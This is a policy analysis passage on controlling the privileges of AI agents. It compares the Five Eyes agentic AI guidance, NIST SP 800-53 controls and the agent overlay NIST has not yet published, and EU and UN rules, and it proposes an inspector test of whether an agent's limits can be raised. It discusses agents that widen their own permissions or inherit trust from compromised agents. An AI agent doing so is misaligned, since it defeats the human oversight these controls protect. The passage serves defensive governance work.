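The most detailed official advice on agents is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published on 1 May 2026. This non-binding guidance is for developers, vendors and operators, especially in government and critical infrastructure.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners treat an agent's privileges as the direct measure of the risk it can introduce. They use "privilege compromise" to mean that an agent has more access than its function needs, even if the excess comes from a configuration mistake or an inherited role. Their examples are a calendar assistant that can read everybody's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. This is broader than unauthorised escalation, because it includes excessive rights that an organisation knowingly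 granted. They also warn of scope creep between agents. If agent A fully trusts agent B, anyone who compromises B can affect A.

The agencies recommend that agents must not modify their own privileges, which protects R. They also recommend that designers or operators, not the agent, decide when an action needs human approval, which protects H. Other recommendations include cryptographic signatures on authorised commands and integrity checks on the agent's task definitions and constraints. If an agent behaves unexpectedly, its permissions should be reduced automatically.

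The agencies advise widening an agent's autonomy in stages, which they call "graduated autonomy", with continuous evaluation guiding each step. Each expansion is then a deliberate decision, so an unauthorised one is easier to recognise. But the guidance doesn't specify how many successful tasks or what error rate would justify the next step.

The agencies' strictest advice is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never give them broad or unrestricted access. An agent approved for such tasks should also be unable to move on to riskier ones by itself. The low-risk limit is hard to reconcile with the rest of the document. The agencies acknowledge that agents already work in critical infrastructure and defence, and they recommend a combination of human and multi-agent approval for high-stakes actions, which a low-risk agent would seldom take. The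 sensible reading is that low-risk use is the default and the later controls are for organisations that go beyond it.

The guidance doesn't define "low-risk", but it suggests classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. A £35 refund has little impact but may be hard to reverse. The customer's name, address and purchases may be sensitive even when the refund is small.

### NIST's controls and the missing overlay for agents

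US federal agencies must follow NIST's SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* adds that contractors must implement it under federal procurement rules and FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud services. It is voluntary for everyone else.

Four of its controls apply directly to the refund agent:

| Control | What it requires | How the retailer could apply it |
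|---|---|---|
| AC-6, least privilege | Only the access that assigned tasks need | The agent can't export the customer database |
| AC-3(2), dual authorisation | Two people's approval for chosen commands or actions | Two managers approve a higher refund limit |
| CM-5, access restrictions for change | Defined, approved and enforced limits on who may change the system | The agent's account can't edit its policy |
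| CM-14, signed components | No installation of chosen components without a signature from an approved source | The updater rejects an unsigned harness |

NIST also publishes baselines, which are starting sets of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. CM-5 is in all three baselines and AC-6 is in the moderate and high ones, but none includes AC-3(2), which covers dual authorisation, or CM-14. An organisation could therefore implement its whole baseline and still let one administrator raise the agent's limit.

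An overlay adapts these controls to a particular technology. NIST began developing overlays for AI in 2025, and its *COSAiS Use Cases* includes one case for single agents and another for several agents working together. An executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence", and on 20 October the project changed its name from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems.

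NIST had not published an overlay for agents by October, when its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, listed only a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive AI from January 2026. In that outline, NIST (2026) put the agent overlay last in a series of five documents, which it planned to finish in 2027 if it had the resources. It also planned to issue drafts of the first two by the end of June 2026, but the page listed neither.

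The outline gives some indication of what the agent overlay will contain. It proposes least privilege, access restrictions for change, software integrity and component authenticity, but not dual authorisation or signed components. The agent overlay may differ, because NIST describes the list as incomplete and the outline covers systems that predict machine failures or screen job applicants. The outline assumes that organisations already have the moderate baseline, which also lacks dual authorisation and signed components. NIST says that organisations won't be required to use the overlays even when they are final.

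### Where the instruments leave gaps

In this table, "named" means that the instrument addresses the subject specifically, and "general" means that only a broader duty covers it.

| Instrument | Binding? | Settings | Credentials | Interfaces | Updates | Administration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 15 | From December 2027 or August 2028 | General | General | General | General | **Gap** |
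| Cyber Resilience Act, Annex I | From December 2027 | Named | Named | Named | Named | General |
| UN Regulation 155 | Yes, for vehicles | Named | Named | Named | Named | Named |
| UN Regulation 156 | Yes, for vehicles | General | **Gap** | **Gap** | Named | **Gap** |
| Directive 3000.09 | Yes, within the department | General | General | General | Named | General |
| Five Eyes guidance | No | Named | Named | Named | Named | Named |
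| SP 800-53 | For US agencies and many contractors | Named | Named | Named | Named | Named |

General law is weakest in the administration column. The AI Act's two-person rule doesn't cover changes to settings, and the Cyber Resilience Act's access controls don't require a second person to approve a wider limit. Delegation between agents is another gap, which the columns don't show. The Five Eyes guidance calls for expiry times and records of the chain of grants, but none of the binding instruments specifically requires a sub-agent's rights to stay within its parent's.

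### Outcomes and tests of compliance

Critics object that most of these texts name an outcome without a way to test for it. A company can't measure whether its system is "resilient" or its protection "appropriate", and an inspector may disagree with the company's judgement after an incident. Fraunhofer FOKUS lists strong and appropriate cybersecurity among the criteria that require a contextual assessment, not a yes-or-no answer. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes "conceptual tests" for appropriate mitigation, but somebody still has to judge whether a system passes them. Biometric Update notes that NIST also leaves organisations to apply its separate principles for agent identity according to risk.

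A common objection to fixed technical rules is that they would soon be out of date, and there is good evidence for it. A law written in 2024 might reasonably have required a person to approve every shell command that a coding agent runs. In a later test by Anthropic, a classifier stopped many more dangerous commands than people did, so the law might have required the weaker control. Similarly, a rule that fixed the length of the authentication code on a car's messages would have become outdated when newer data buses made longer codes possible.

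EU law sets the required outcomes and leaves technical detail to standards, which committees can revise more easily. A provider that follows an official harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the law. This works only if the standards arrive in time. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cites their late preparation as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. The late standards therefore helped to delay the legal duty.

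Better tests may also be hard to write at present. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that evaluations of agents can give different results after small changes in wording and only partly reflect real use, and that such gaps can make reliable validation nearly impossible. This is a strong reason not to put a pass mark for a model's behaviour into law, but a weaker reason to leave permissions untested, because permissions are set in ordinary software that an inspector can check.

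Regulation 156 shows that a rule can be specific without prescribing a technology. An update either enables a function that was disabled at approval or it doesn't, whatever language the software is written in. A regulator could apply the same approach to agents by having an inspector log in with the agent's credentials and try to raise its limit, attach a tool and switch off its log. The system would fail if any attempt succeeded. The test would be as meaningful for a model released in ten years as for one released today, although passing it wouldn't show that the agent uses its permitted actions well.
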